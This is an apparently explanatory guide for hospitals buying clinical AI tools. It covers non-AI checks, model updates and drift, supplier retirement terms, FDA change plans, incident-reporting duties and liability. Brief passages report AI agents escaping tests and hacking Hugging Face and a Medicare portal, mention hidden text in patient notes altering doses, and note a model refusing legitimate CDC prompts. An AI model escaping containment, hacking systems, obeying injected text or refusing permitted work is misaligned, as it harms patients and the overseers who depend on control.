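| Always require a non-AI check | Dose limits and patient caps | Possibly a token check, such as one that confirms the scan is complete | Possibly a keyword filter that misses unusual descriptions |
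| Require one where the hazard can be specified | Dose limits and patient caps | A maximum wait for every unread scan | No power to end a call or lower its priority |
| Accept any check shown to be independent | Possible, but the vendor needs many real errors to prove it | More practical, since radiologists read every scan and can find missed bleeds | Difficult, since dispatchers often don't learn what happened to the patient |
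| Leave it to the vendor | Perhaps a second model that shares many errors | Perhaps a second model, with no limit on waiting | Perhaps only an instruction that the dispatcher stays responsible |

If buyers require a non-AI check in every product, a vendor can satisfy the requirement with a check that does almost nothing. A filter that flags only the phrase "not breathing" would miss a caller who says her husband has turned blue. The filter might even make things worse if the dispatcher assumes it would have caught anything urgent.

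Accepting any check shown to be independent is fairer to vendors and leaves room for AI checkers that work well, but independence is hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that an AI checker catches at least 90% of the infusion tool's dangerous errors, a vendor would need to test it on 29 of them and miss none. These should be errors the tool actually made, because a checker that easily spots planted mistakes may still share the tool's blind spots. Reviewers would have to examine about 29,000 recommendations to find 29 dangerous errors, which would take one hospital about seven months. A vendor with 100 such customers could collect them in a few days if the customers shared the work. Changing either the tool's model or the checker's would require a new test.

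A fixed rule is much easier to test. The pump's limit works the same way whether a rate of 4 millilitres an hour is invented or real, so the hospital can try every possible rate in an afternoon.

Letting the vendor choose the check is risky when a product can injure someone, because the vendor has an incentive to pick the cheapest one, and having the model review its own work costs very little. Leaving the choice to the vendor is reasonable for a product that drafts letters.

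For all three products, buyers do best to require a non-AI check where the hazard can be specified. Suppose the triage tool misses 20 bleeds a year. A second AI model that also missed half of those bleeds and caught 90% of the others would leave 11 undetected. The 60-minute limit wouldn't identify any of the 20, but a radiologist would see each one soon after the hour was up. The hospital should require the time limit and treat the second model as optional. It also needs enough radiologists, since the limit won't help if 30 scans reach the top of the list at once.

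For emergency calls, a check must never hold up an ambulance while someone investigates a disagreement. If the assistant and the dispatcher disagree, the service should use the higher priority. But if the service takes 100,000 calls a year and the assistant wrongly raises the priority of 2%, the service will send five or six extra urgent responses a day, and each could leave another patient waiting. The service should measure this error rate in a silent trial before it lets the assistant influence dispatch.

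Under this policy, someone must also decide which hazards can be specified, and a vendor deciding alone may conclude that very few can. The buyer should therefore require the vendor, for each hazard on its list that could cause serious injury, either to provide a non-AI check or to explain in writing why no rule would work and what it will do instead. For the triage tool, the vendor could truthfully answer that nobody can define a bleed, but that answer would be incomplete because the hospital can still define how long a scan may wait.

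## Updates and drift after deployment

The hospital tests one version of the tool on one group of patients. The vendor or the model supplier may later change the model. Even if the model stays the same, the patients, the data or the way staff work may change, a problem called drift. In either case, the old test results may no longer describe how the tool performs on the ward.

Drift can come from a decision that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose the tool gets 5% of rates wrong for patients with failing kidneys, who account for 1,000 of its 50,000 recommendations a year, and about 0.9% wrong for everyone else, which adds up to the usual 500 wrong rates. If the hospital opens a kidney unit and those patients' share triples, the total rises to about 580 with no change to the software. The pharmacy might also switch to morphine bags that are twice as strong, so that 2 millilitres an hour delivers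 double the dose the tool assumed. The hospital knows about such changes before the vendor does, so the contract should require the hospital to report them and the vendor to say in writing whether the tool needs retesting.

### Controls on a change of model

The hospital first needs a *fixed version* of everything that affects the rate, including the model, the vendor's instructions to it, its settings and any backup model. The vendor should name a dated release, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, because a name ending in "latest" can point to a different model next month. Changing the model can also make some settings unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, newer Claude models reject any non-default value for "temperature", which controls how random the text is. A vendor that had changed this setting to make its dose recommendations more consistent would need another method.

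Model suppliers email advance notice of changes only to their own customers, so the vendor should pass any notice on to the hospital within two working days and state what will change and when. American public buyers can't rely on existing rules for this, since M-25-22 only suggests that agencies consider requiring notice of new features, and the GSA clause gives vendors seven days to report a harmful change.

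For *retesting*, the hospital can use the second set of hidden cases it kept back before signing. It then repeats the silent trial, comparing the new version with the old one. Checking that the software still runs is not enough, because a replacement model can drop fields from its output "while nothing crashes and error rates stay flat", according to a summary of Microsoft's advice on changing models (news.baeke.info, 2026). For the infusion tool, the missing field could be the drug's concentration.

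A *staged release* starts with one ward. A ward with a tenth of the hospital's patients would produce only about 190 recommendations in two weeks. Even if none of them contained a dangerous error, the dangerous error rate could still be as high as 1.6% by the 3/*n* rule. So a staged release mainly limits how many patients a bad update reaches. The hospital should also find out which of the vendor's other customers received the update first and what went wrong there.

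Rollback works only if the old version is still available. Once Amazon's cloud service gives notice that it will retire a model, customers who don't use that model for 15 days may lose access to it (AWS's *Model lifecycle*). A vendor that switched models after the notice and found a serious fault 20 days later might be unable to switch back. It can reduce this risk by running some test cases on the old version every week.

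The last control is a minimum period during which the old version stays available after the switch. Its maximum length depends mostly on the model supplier.

### What model suppliers promise

The table compares the published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud host. Several of these companies resell models that others built.

| Supplier or host | Notice before a model retires | Limits |
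|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months, three for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Some cloud partners set their own dates |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | No extensions; shorter notice in an emergency |
| AWS, models launched since September 7, 2026 | Six months for most, 45 days for others | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |
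| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | New access blocked one month before retirement |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | May change to match the model supplier's schedule |

Suppose the vendor needs 15 days to adapt its product to a new model and run the hidden cases, and the hospital then needs 22 days for a silent trial of 3,000 recommendations. With six months' notice, the hospital could use the new version for about 145 days while the old one was still available. With 60 days' notice, it would have 23 days, and with 14 days' notice, the old model would be gone before the vendor had finished its work. Microsoft's government cloud typically offers only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap, so a VA hospital using it couldn't finish its silent trial before the old version was retired.

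A vendor that promises to keep the same version for five years may be promising something it doesn't control. If it uses a model hosted by Microsoft with the usual 18-month life, it will have to change models at least three times. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own servers. Some suppliers also make private arrangements. OpenAI, for example, offers some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. The hospital should ask to see any such agreement.

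Published notice periods also may not hold. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, but OpenAI's policy promises six for generally available models. The announcement doesn't explain the difference, and a customer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets AWS change or discontinue any model on its service "at any time with notice". The hospital should ask which published notice periods also appear in the vendor's own contract with the supplier.

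When a model is retired, Microsoft automatically moves customers on its standard service to a replacement unless they have turned this off. On March 31, 2026, it moved users of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. If that happened to the infusion tool, an untested model would start recommending morphine rates overnight. With automatic upgrades off, the service stops on the retirement date, which is safer for this tool because the ward has rehearsed its fallback.

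### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

If the tool is a medical device, the vendor may also need the FDA's permission for a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency review planned changes as part of the original application, so the vendor can make them later without applying again. The FDA's August 2025 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, recommends that the plan have three parts, which *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes in detail.

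The description of modifications lists specific, limited, verifiable changes. It also covers how often they may happen, whether they are automatic, and whether they apply everywhere or only at one site. For the infusion tool, one entry might be using an additional blood test to estimate kidney function.

The modification protocol describes how the vendor will develop, test and release each change. It covers the data, any retraining, the results an update must achieve, and a check that performance hasn't fallen elsewhere. It also covers how the vendor will tell users about an update, monitor it and decide whether to roll it back. The infusion tool's protocol might require testing on 3,000 cases that the developers have never seen, including 300 involving patients with failing kidneys.

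The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. For example, the additional blood test might make rates more accurate for kidney patients but cause the tool to withhold more answers at hospitals whose laboratories don't run it.

Changes made under the plan must stay within the device's intended use, and the vendor must carry them out exactly as the plan describes. In Brown and Szewczyk's example, a plan can cover retraining a patient-monitoring model to reduce false alarms, but not adding a new kind of prediction. Most changes outside the plan need a new application.

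Replacing the supplier's whole model would be hard to describe as a specific, limited change, because it could alter every answer. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and the FDA has to review the replacement, the supplier may retire the old model before the FDA clears the new one. The hospital should ask the vendor what it would do in that case, and whether the ward could work without the tool for several months.

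The FDA's public summary of a device gives only a high-level description of its plan, so the hospital should ask the vendor for:

- the full list of authorized changes, with the automatic ones marked
- the results each update must achieve, and what the latest one achieved for patients with failing kidneys
- the version history and the notices sent to users
- the monitoring triggers and the conditions for rollback.

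If the tool is exempt from device rules, no such plan will exist, but the contract can require the vendor to write one and hand over the same information.

### How long a rise in errors takes to detect

Suppose the tool's error rate is known to be 1% and drift doubles it. The hospital has pharmacists check a random sample of recommendations. It wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 1%, and an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has reached 2%. The approximate number of cases it needs is

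*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. With 0.01 and 0.02, the answer is about 790. A weekly sample of 50 would take 16 weeks, or almost four months. In that time the tool would give about 308 wrong rates instead of 154. If one in ten is still dangerous, that means about 31 dangerous errors instead of 15.

A 60-day notice leaves 23 days for rollback. To notice the doubling in that time, pharmacists would have to check about 240 cases a week, which would take 20 hours at five minutes each. Six months' notice would give them enough time to use the ordinary sample.

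Random sampling is even slower to detect errors that are rare or concentrated in one group of patients. If the hospital counted only dangerous errors, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 8,000 cases, or three years at 50 a week. If the error rate tripled from 5% to 15% only for patients with failing kidneys, the overall rate would rise from 1% to just 1.2%, and random sampling at the same pace would take more than six years to detect the change. Checking every recommendation for those patients would take under two hours a week and would probably reveal the change in about three weeks.

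The calculation also assumes that the hospital tests only once, at the end. If staff check the running total every week and react the first time it seems high, they will have more false alarms than planned. The CUSUM method is designed for continuous checking. Here it would add 0.69 to a score for each wrong answer and subtract 0.01 for each right one, without letting the score fall below zero. The hospital would investigate when the score passes a level it chose in advance by simulation.

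The fixed checks give a faster signal because they run on every recommendation. If the dose limits and patient caps normally block 10 or 11 recommendations a week, a doubling would probably show within a week. But the number of blocks wouldn't reveal hazards that the rules don't cover.

After an alarm, the hospital can investigate what changed by rerunning a fixed set of old cases that it runs every month. If the error rate on those cases has risen, the model or something around it has probably changed, whatever the vendor says. If the results are the same, drift is more likely. One thread on OpenAI's forum concerns a model that changed automatically although the customer's configuration stayed the same. A single complaint proves little, but this test would let a hospital check for such changes itself.

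### The dispute over vendor control

A supplier that can change a model remotely can repair a dangerous fault at every hospital within a day, but it can also change or withdraw a model that a hospital has tested and depends on. American courts have been considering this trade-off in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's reasons included Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). AFPI, a policy group that supported the government in court, argued that a vendor's power to withhold or alter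 critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, two to one. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". It also held that the 2018 procurement security law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate subversion but not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions.

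A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The government had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with that ruling under the narrower law.

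On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

Neither ruling governs a hospital's contract, but the facts are useful. The two courts were largely describing different points in time. A supplier may be unable to change a version that runs on someone else's systems but still decide how the next version behaves. A fixed version therefore protects a buyer only until the buyer has to upgrade.

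A hospital may also have less protection than the Pentagon did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government version of Claude had a safeguard that monitored use but couldn't intervene, while the commercial version has safeguards that sometimes can. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If stricter safeguards made the infusion tool refuse questions about morphine, the ward would need its fallback immediately.

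### Frozen versions and urgent fixes

Freezing a version also preserves its faults and security holes. Suppose an update would prevent 10 of the tool's 50 dangerous errors a year. Waiting a month to test it would allow about one extra dangerous error. But if the update doubled the error rate and the hospital took four months to notice, it would cause about 17 extra ones. With these figures, a month of testing that reliably catches bad updates prevents more errors than it allows if more than about one update in 20 is bad.

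The objection is much stronger when the fault is severe. A month is too long to wait for a fix if a flaw lets text hidden in a patient's notes change the recommended dose. However, the hospital can freeze the model without freezing the surrounding software. Microsoft keeps the weights of its generally available models unchanged but still applies security patches that, it says, don't affect outputs.

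The contract should also separate the power to stop the tool from the power to change its answers. Stopping it sends the ward to a fallback that staff have rehearsed, while a new model may make mistakes that nobody has seen. The hospital could agree to these terms for urgent fixes:

- The vendor installs security patches that can't affect the recommended rate at once, and the hospital runs a short test afterwards.
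- The vendor can stop the tool at any time, for everyone or for one drug or group of patients, and must phone the hospital's named contact as it does so.
- The vendor can't install a different model or loosen a check without the hospital's approval, even in an emergency.
- The hospital tests an urgent model repair on its most difficult hidden cases within 24 hours. If the repair passes, a pharmacist approves every rate for the affected patients until the full retest is complete.
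- Emergency approval expires after 30 days unless the repaired version has passed the full retest.

For patients with failing kidneys, the pharmacist would have to approve about 19 rates a week, which is manageable. If the fault affected every patient, one pharmacist couldn't keep up, so the hospital would have to keep the tool switched off on most wards until the retest was done.

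## Incident reporting between vendor, buyer and regulator

A vendor can't stop or repair a faulty tool until it learns of the fault. After a dangerous error, the hospital and the vendor may need to inform each other, either may need to report to a regulator, and the vendor may need to inform its other customers. Most laws deal with reports to regulators, though US device law also requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to manufacturers. Manufacturers usually notify customers when they recall or correct a device, but only after deciding what to do. While a vendor is still investigating a wrong dose at one hospital, its other customers probably have a right to know only if their contracts give them one.

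In 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

The table lists the main legal duties. The American device rules come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* and apply only if the product is legally a medical device.

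| Law and status | Trigger | Reporter | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting, in force | Device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | Manufacturer | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 work days if the FDA asks or the public needs urgent protection |
| FDA device reporting, in force | Death that a device may have contributed to | Hospital | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
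| FDA device reporting, in force | Serious injury that a device may have contributed to | Hospital | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (2017), in force | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | Manufacturer | National device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline; 2 for a serious public health threat |
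| EU AI Act, Article 73, tied to the postponed high-risk rules | Incident that leads to death, serious harm or certain other damage | Provider of high-risk AI | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread violations or disrupted critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Model supplier | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
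| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | State emergency services office, or a public safety authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

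A European hospital shouldn't count on incident reporting under Article 73 of the EU AI Act until the Act's high-risk rules apply, and even then the article will add little for medical devices. As adopted in 2024, it requires reports about AI in medical devices only for violations of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the medical device rules. It matters more for other high-risk products, such as AI that helps run a power grid. The European Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction under the draft may include a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or downtime. Buyers can already use that list in their contracts.

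The state laws apply to frontier models, the most capable ones, and would not cover an error such as a wrong morphine rate. California's law covers disasters, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. New York uses essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, as does Illinois, whose law also starts in 2027 with a 72-hour deadline. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the recent cases in which AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other systems has clearly met that definition. New York will also let the public report critical safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, but the narrow definition still applies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents.

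### How a wrong dose can escape these rules

Suppose a patient with failing kidneys dies after the infusion tool recommends too much morphine. Staff may blame the illness because the patient was already very ill. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) sets a low threshold by requiring the hospital to report the death if the device "may have been" a factor. But the hospital need not report it if someone qualified to make a medical judgment reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute. That person must see what the tool recommended to reach a sound conclusion.

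The nurse's mistake in confirming the rate doesn't cancel the duty to report, since the federal rules list user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury. The AI Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), likewise counts harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". But a hospital may well record the event as the nurse's medication error and never mention the tool.

If the nurse refuses the rate, the hospital doesn't have to report the malfunction under the FDA's rules. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, but it may never hear about it. The hospital can tell the manufacturer by phone. The FDA counts any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device is unsafe or performs badly as a complaint, which the manufacturer must evaluate and keep on file.

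The AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Fischer and Presta point out that it arguably doesn't even cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the hack caused no injury or other listed harm. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. EU device law is better because it includes incidents that might have led to serious harm.

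A wrong answer may not look like a malfunction either. The federal rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, which include every claim in the device's labeling, or otherwise perform as intended. A general claim of 99% accuracy would be as weak here as in Annex G of the EU clauses. But if the vendor claims that the tool adjusts each rate to the latest kidney result, a rate that ignores that result is plainly a malfunction, so the hospital should push for specific claims in the labeling.

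Some failures are invisible in any single case, so a system built on reports about individual patients won't reveal them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right about the odds. But if it reports 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly miscalibrated.

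### What the FDA's database can show

The FDA has collected device reports in a database called MAUDE, which it planned to replace in May 2026 with a new system, AEMS. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These products weren't necessarily the worst, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and their makers may have been more diligent about reporting.

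None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, about 22% lacked a date and 13% lacked an occupation. A missing location is a particular problem for AI because its performance can vary from one hospital to another.

Some reports were in the wrong category. According to both reports filed as deaths, the device was not to blame. In a report filed as an injury, a heart test had wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain, and the company traced the error to an analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider this report misclassified. A hospital would still want it, because the wrong result reached the patient's doctor.

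A device with few reports can also have a serious problem. One platform for remotely monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both concerned its failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. In the overlapping sample of 691 devices whose recalls Lin, Jain and colleagues counted, 36 devices accounted for all 489 reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may have worked well, or their failures may have gone unreported.

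Near misses seem especially scarce in incident reports. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Most of the others described hazards that hadn't yet hurt anyone. In the earlier risk estimate for the infusion tool, nurses refused 30 dangerous rates a year and confirmed 20, two of which caused serious harm. That is 15 near misses for each serious injury, so a system that receives mostly injury reports leaves out most of the events people could learn from.

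*National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts hospitals' share of MAUDE reports at about 0.5%, compared with 3.3–8.6% for medical institutions in Israel. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons staff don't report device problems, including not connecting the event with the device and not knowing how to report it. Buyers will also find the records hard to search because the official naming systems for devices have no AI-specific codes, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*.

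A vendor's statement that "there are no FDA reports about our product" is very weak evidence of safety. The hospital should instead ask for a summary of the vendor's complaint file, including complaints the vendor decided not to report, and for the number of recommendations the tool made over the same period.

### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has long run a confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices. In August 2026 it extended the network to AI errors (ECRI, 2026). The network accepts near misses and covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled medical devices, so a hospital could use it even if the infusion tool were exempt from device rules.

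ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 31% had come across an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an error had reached a patient or affected a care decision, and 35% were unsure. The survey is small and relies on what leaders happened to hear, so it can't provide an error rate. It is still worrying that 35% were unsure, because knowing about such errors is part of their job.

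In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable. A hospital that joins could learn how its tool performs elsewhere, which can't be measured by a network that relies on reports.

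Schabacker also advised that, before introducing a tool, hospitals decide who has the authority to intervene. Overriding one output, suspending the tool across a unit and restoring it are separate decisions. For the infusion tool, any nurse could refuse a rate, and the nurse in charge of a ward could switch the tool off there. Only the chief pharmacist and a clinical engineer, acting together, could turn it back on.

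### A model incident clause

The hospital could put these terms in the contract:

1. An incident is any dangerous error by the tool, whether or not anyone acts on it and whether or not staff also made a mistake. It includes near misses, failures of a safety check, and any fall in performance below the level stated in the contract.
2. Whoever learns of an incident first phones the other side's named contact, day or night. The deadline is 4 hours if the error affected a patient's treatment and 24 hours if a person stopped it in time. The vendor confirms what it knows in writing within 4 hours of the call. Neither side may wait until it knows the cause. The vendor reports errors that an automatic check blocked in a weekly summary.
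3. Both sides immediately preserve the inputs, the output, the model version and settings, the results of each check, and the record of what staff saw and did. The vendor suspends automatic deletion and asks the model supplier to do the same. Both sides keep these records for at least two years, and longer if a patient could still bring a claim.
4. Within three working days, the vendor runs the same case at least 30 times on the same version and gives the hospital every answer.
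5. The vendor provides a preliminary cause within five working days and a full analysis within 30 days. The analysis explains why each safeguard failed and identifies other patients who may have been affected.
6. The vendor warns its other customers within 24 hours of finding that they could be at risk, without identifying the hospital or the patient. It tells the model supplier if the model may be at fault. It also sends this hospital the same warnings about incidents elsewhere.
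7. Either side may report an incident to a regulator or a patient safety body, and share the records with it as privacy law allows, without asking the other's permission. No confidentiality term overrides this right.
8. An incident notice is not an admission of fault. Either side may still use the preserved records as evidence.

The 72 hours allowed by the GSA clause would be too long here, since the tool makes about 410 recommendations in that time. Fischer and Presta recount that after one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, the company took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The rule against waiting to find the cause before reporting is meant to prevent such a delay, and the named contact is there to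 keep reports from going to a general inbox.

If the model makes the error one time in ten, a single rerun has a 90% chance of missing it, but 30 reruns have a 4% chance. The vendor should do these reruns promptly because the model supplier may soon retire that version.

Federal rules require a hospital to keep its file on a reportable device event for two years. Patients often have longer to sue, especially when the patient is a child, so the hospital's lawyers should decide how long to keep the file.

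Reporting a failure to the model supplier could protect patients whose hospitals use a different vendor's product. Longpre and Appel (2025) observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers who find a flaw often tell only one AI developer, though other companies' products may have the same flaw. They propose a central body to pass such reports to everyone affected.

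### One dangerous dose, hour by hour

Suppose the tool loses its connection to the hospital's laboratory at 23:00. A blood test at midnight shows that a 75 kg patient's kidneys are failing, but the result never reaches the tool. At 01:00 the patient is in pain while receiving 2 millilitres of morphine an hour, and the tool recommends increasing the rate to 3 when the right rate is 1.

The recommendation passes every automatic check. The last result the tool received is only four hours old and looks normal, so the patient's cap is 3, the same as the fixed limit. Going from 2 to 3 raises the rate by exactly half, which doesn't need a pharmacist's approval.

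| Time | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | A nurse confirms the rate of 3 | The tool logs the rate and the blood result it used |
| 05:00 | Another nurse finds the patient hard to wake, stops the morphine and calls the emergency team, who give a drug that reverses it | Nobody knows yet |
| 05:15 | The nurse in charge switches the tool off for morphine, and a pharmacist checks every other patient receiving it | Nobody knows yet |
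| 05:45 | The hospital phones the vendor and copies the pump and laboratory records | The on-call engineer suspends deletion and records the model version |
| 07:00 | Staff find the broken connection and switch the tool off for every drug whose dose depends on the kidneys | The engineer confirms that the tool used the old result and that other hospitals have the same type of connection |
| 09:45 | The doctor has told the patient's family what happened | Deadline for the written notice of what the vendor knows |
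| 07:00 the next day | A pharmacist continues to set the affected rates | Deadline for warning the other hospitals |
| Third working day | Staff send the case to ECRI | Deadline for the 30 repeat runs |
| Fifth working day | The hospital reviews the preliminary cause | Deadline for the preliminary cause |
| Tenth work day | Legal deadline for the written report of a serious injury to the manufacturer | The vendor continues its analysis |
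| Day 30 | The hospital reviews the full analysis | Deadline for the full analysis, and the legal deadline for reporting to the FDA |

The morphine concentration was 1 milligram per millilitre, so the patient received 12 milligrams instead of 4 over four hours. The injury probably counts as serious under the FDA's rules because it was life-threatening.

If the hospital and the vendor had each used all the time the law allows, the vendor would have heard after about 14 days and the FDA after about 44. The tool makes about 6,000 recommendations in 44 days at this hospital alone. The vendor would have had only five work days to tell the FDA if it had decided that it had to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

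The repeat runs would probably show that the model gives a reasonable rate for the data it received. The fault is in the product around it, which treated a four-hour-old result as current without checking whether the laboratory connection was working. Blaming "AI error" or the nurse would miss this. The vendor can make the tool withhold its answer whenever the connection is down, and the chief pharmacist and clinical engineer can test that by unplugging it before they allow the tool back into use.

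The vendor may also have to report the repair to the FDA. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require manufacturers to promptly report certain corrections that reduce a risk to health. Changes that only improve performance are exempt, so the hospital should object if the vendor's release notes describe this repair as an "improvement".

### Would broad triggers produce too many reports?

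The infusion tool's rules block about 546 recommendations a year at each hospital, of which 500 are false alarms. If 100 hospitals phoned the vendor about every block, it would receive about 150 calls a day, and a call about a patient who had stopped breathing could easily get lost among them.

This is why the clause puts automatic blocks in a weekly summary. Only about four dangerous errors a year get past the rules at each hospital, so 100 hospitals would make at most about eight urgent calls a week in total. The FDA made a similar compromise in 2018, when it began letting eligible manufacturers report many malfunctions in quarterly summaries instead of one at a time.

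The vendor still has to read the summaries. If the system makes six dangerous errors a year at each hospital because it doesn't account for failing kidneys, 100 hospitals will report about 12 a week. The vendor should notice this within days if it sorts the reports by cause. If it doesn't sort them, the reports are useless, so the hospital should ask to see what the vendor concluded from the last quarter's summaries.

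### Protecting people who report

Vendors and nurses may both worry that a report will become evidence against them. The federal device rules offer some reassurance, since a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or any employee caused the event, and the FDA generally can't disclose which hospital filed it. The European Commission takes the same position on reports about general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

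After a TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program in 1975 for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

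American hospitals have a similar arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They can send their analyses of errors to listed patient safety organizations, and courts usually can't force them to disclose those analyses. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or legally required reports. Hospitals should keep the tool's log with their ordinary records, where an injured patient can still obtain it.

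These programs mostly protect people who report their own mistakes, so they are a better model for handling the nurse's reports than the vendor's. The hospital should promise not to discipline a nurse who promptly reports an honest mistake, even if the mistake was confirming a wrong rate from the tool. Otherwise the nurse has good reason not to report near misses, which nobody else may have seen.

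The vendor needs less protection because it is selling the product and can insure itself. An agreement that a notice is not an admission of fault binds only the hospital and the vendor, so an injured patient could still try to use the notice in court. The vendor can reduce that risk by limiting its first notice to facts, such as the time, the drug, the recommended rate and the model version. If it refuses to share even those facts without a release from liability, the hospital should not sign.

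## Warranties, indemnities and liability caps

A vendor has a strong reason to want a release from liability, because one wrong dose can cost several times what the hospital pays for the tool. For example, the tool might cost $400,000 a year, and an injured patient might win $3 million from the hospital. The liability clauses apply together when the hospital tries to recover that money from the vendor, though lawyers often negotiate them one at a time.

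### How a claim moves through the contract

The hospital usually starts with a warranty, a contractual promise that the product has a stated quality. The vendor makes an *express warranty* in words, such as "the tool uses the latest kidney result". The law adds *implied warranties*. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most American sales of goods, goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. They must also suit the buyer's particular purpose if the seller knows that purpose and knows the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. Courts don't always apply these rules to software that runs on a vendor's servers.

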